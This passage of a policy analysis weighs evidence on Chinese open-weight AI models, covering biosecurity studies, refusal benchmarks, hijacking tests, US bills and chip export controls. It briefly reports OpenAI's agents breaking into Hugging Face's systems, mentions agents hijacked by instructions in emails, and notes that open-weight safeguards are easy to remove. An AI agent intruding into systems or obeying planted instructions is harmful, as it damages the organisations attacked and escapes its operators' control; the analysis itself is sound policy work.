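CAISI's published scores for V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 cover general science but include no test of dangerous biological ability. The closest evidence is the RAND study led by Steph Guerra, which found that several open-weight models had biological abilities comparable to those of frontier models and safeguards that were easy to remove. Guerra does not say in the account which of the models were Chinese, so it supports concern about open-weight models in general.

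Guerra also acknowledged the study's limits, saying that it is hard to test whether a model would help someone through a whole attack and that researchers have to rely on "snapshots" of parts of it. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), she said that most of the dangerous thresholds in biology had "not yet been crossed". She was more worried about open biological design tools and data, particularly from universities, than a debate about DeepSeek and Kimi would suggest.

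SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* tests how often models refuse dangerous biology questions. The most cautious model refused almost all of them, and the least cautious refused under 10%. The most cautious open-weight model refused fewer than half. SecureBio estimates that closed models are only about four months ahead of open-weight models in ability, and worries that the closed models' good safeguards therefore offer limited protection. This worry is reasonable, but the four-month gap matters less if the models' abilities help novices little. Nobody has published a laboratory trial that gave novices a Chinese model.

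Developers also seem to do little of the testing that would help. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026) proposed four kinds of evaluation suited to models that users can modify, and reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family's evaluations included all four kinds, and most included none.

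There is also evidence in favour of open models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, calls that overstated because attackers adapt much faster than a hospital can. One incident can't settle their disagreement, but it does show that assessments of what open models enable should include defence. It also complicates the case for banning Chinese models outright, since an American company used one to defend itself against agents built on American models.

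### Bills about Chinese models

The oldest proposal matches the evidence best. In June 2025, John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Republican and Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, introduced the No Adversarial AI Act. MeriTalk reports that it would stop federal agencies from buying or using models from companies such as DeepSeek without special approval. The hijacking tests published three months later gave the bill's supporters a good argument, because an AI agent that follows instructions in a stranger's email would clearly be dangerous in a federal agency.

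But the bill sorts models by country of origin, and GLM-5.2's results show that origin is becoming a poor guide to how easily a model can be hijacked. Supporters could answer that they worry about Chinese law, hidden backdoors and dependence on a rival, none of which a hijacking score measures. That position is coherent, but it means better test results would not change their minds, so they shouldn't present the tests as the reason for the bill.

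Restricting private companies would be harder. Lawmakers were examining American firms' use of Chinese models by July 2026, according to Slashdot's *Lawmakers Probe Growing Use of Chinese AI Models In US Companies* (2026). In the article, Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, called a ban "ultimately impossible" because the files are freely available online, and said it could raise free-speech problems. The article also gave the option of telling companies about the risks. CAISI's reports already do this, and companies can act on results such as hijacking rates without a new law.

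A procurement ban or a warning does little about dangerous abilities. An attacker is unlikely to follow federal purchasing rules, and Congress can't stop a company in Beijing from publishing a model. The Next Web reports that the voluntary American testing system does not yet cover open models, so it would not help either.

Other bills deal with distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026) describes an April draft by Representative Bill Huizenga that would have the government identify Chinese and Russian entities that copy American models this way and consider sanctioning them. Nextgov's *Tech Bills of the Week* (2026) reports that Senator Bill Hagerty introduced the BLADE Act in August for a similar purpose. Benchmarks are weak evidence for these bills,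 because a Chinese model that scores about as well as an older American one may have been trained on its answers, or its developers may have solved the same problems themselves. Records of suspicious queries would be far better evidence.

### What a gap says about chip controls

Limiting sales of advanced chips to China is the policy that people most often connect with the gap between American and Chinese models. But they can use almost any gap to support almost any view of that policy.

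| | For controls | Against controls |
|---|---|---|
| The gap is wide | The controls are working, so keep them | America is far enough ahead to sell chips safely |
| The gap is narrow | The lead is fragile, so tighten the controls | The controls have failed, so drop them |

In his December 2025 testimony, Logan Graham of Anthropic argued for export controls on the grounds that US models were well ahead and that the controls had held Chinese models back. Lutnick's Commerce Department had also announced a wide US lead that September. The administration nevertheless agreed in December to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. There is no sign that the DeepSeek evaluation caused this decision, but the two are consistent if officials believed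 that the US lead was safe.

To judge whether chip controls work, analysts need to estimate what the gap would be without them, as well as measure the actual gap. Suppose CAISI finds that Chinese models are eight months behind. The controls added six months if the models would have been two months behind with unlimited chips, but nothing if they would have been eight months behind anyway.

Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, also affects the gap. It might let a developer with few chips stay close behind, but it might also keep a developer with plenty of chips from getting ahead, because a model has to exist before anyone can distill it. The Decoder suggests distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. A distilled model could easily lack an ability if the American company blocks questions about it. Some Chinese developers may also have used restricted chips,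 by smuggling them or renting computers in other countries. If so, the test scores reflect the chip controls as governments enforced them, and stricter enforcement might produce a different gap.

Changes over time are a little more informative. UK AISI's estimate of the gap in hacking fell from between six and ten months in 2025 to between four and seven in July 2026. Chinese developers narrowed it largely without the newly approved American chips, since none had shipped by May and GLM-5.2 came out in mid-June. The gap might have narrowed faster without export controls, so this doesn't prove the controls useless, though an opponent could argue that it does. Better evidence would include how many chips each developer used, how much it copied, and whether its progress slowed after a particular rule took effect.

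Lau and colleagues attribute the push for tighter controls in late 2026 mainly to a spy scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive and to revelations about how the Commerce Department had policed chip sales. Members of Congress want to attach several measures to the annual defence bill, including a permanent ban on selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. House leaders of both parties support adding chip restrictions. Lau and colleagues cite no benchmark, jailbreak rate or biology test as a reason for the push or the proposed measures.

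Another part of the security argument for chip controls on China is that they could keep Chinese open-weight models a few months further behind, giving defenders more time to repair software and improve DNA screening before similar abilities became available without monitoring. The value of this delay depends on whether defenders use the time. It also depends on American developers, because chip controls on China do not stop a company such as OpenAI from publishing an equally capable open-weight model.
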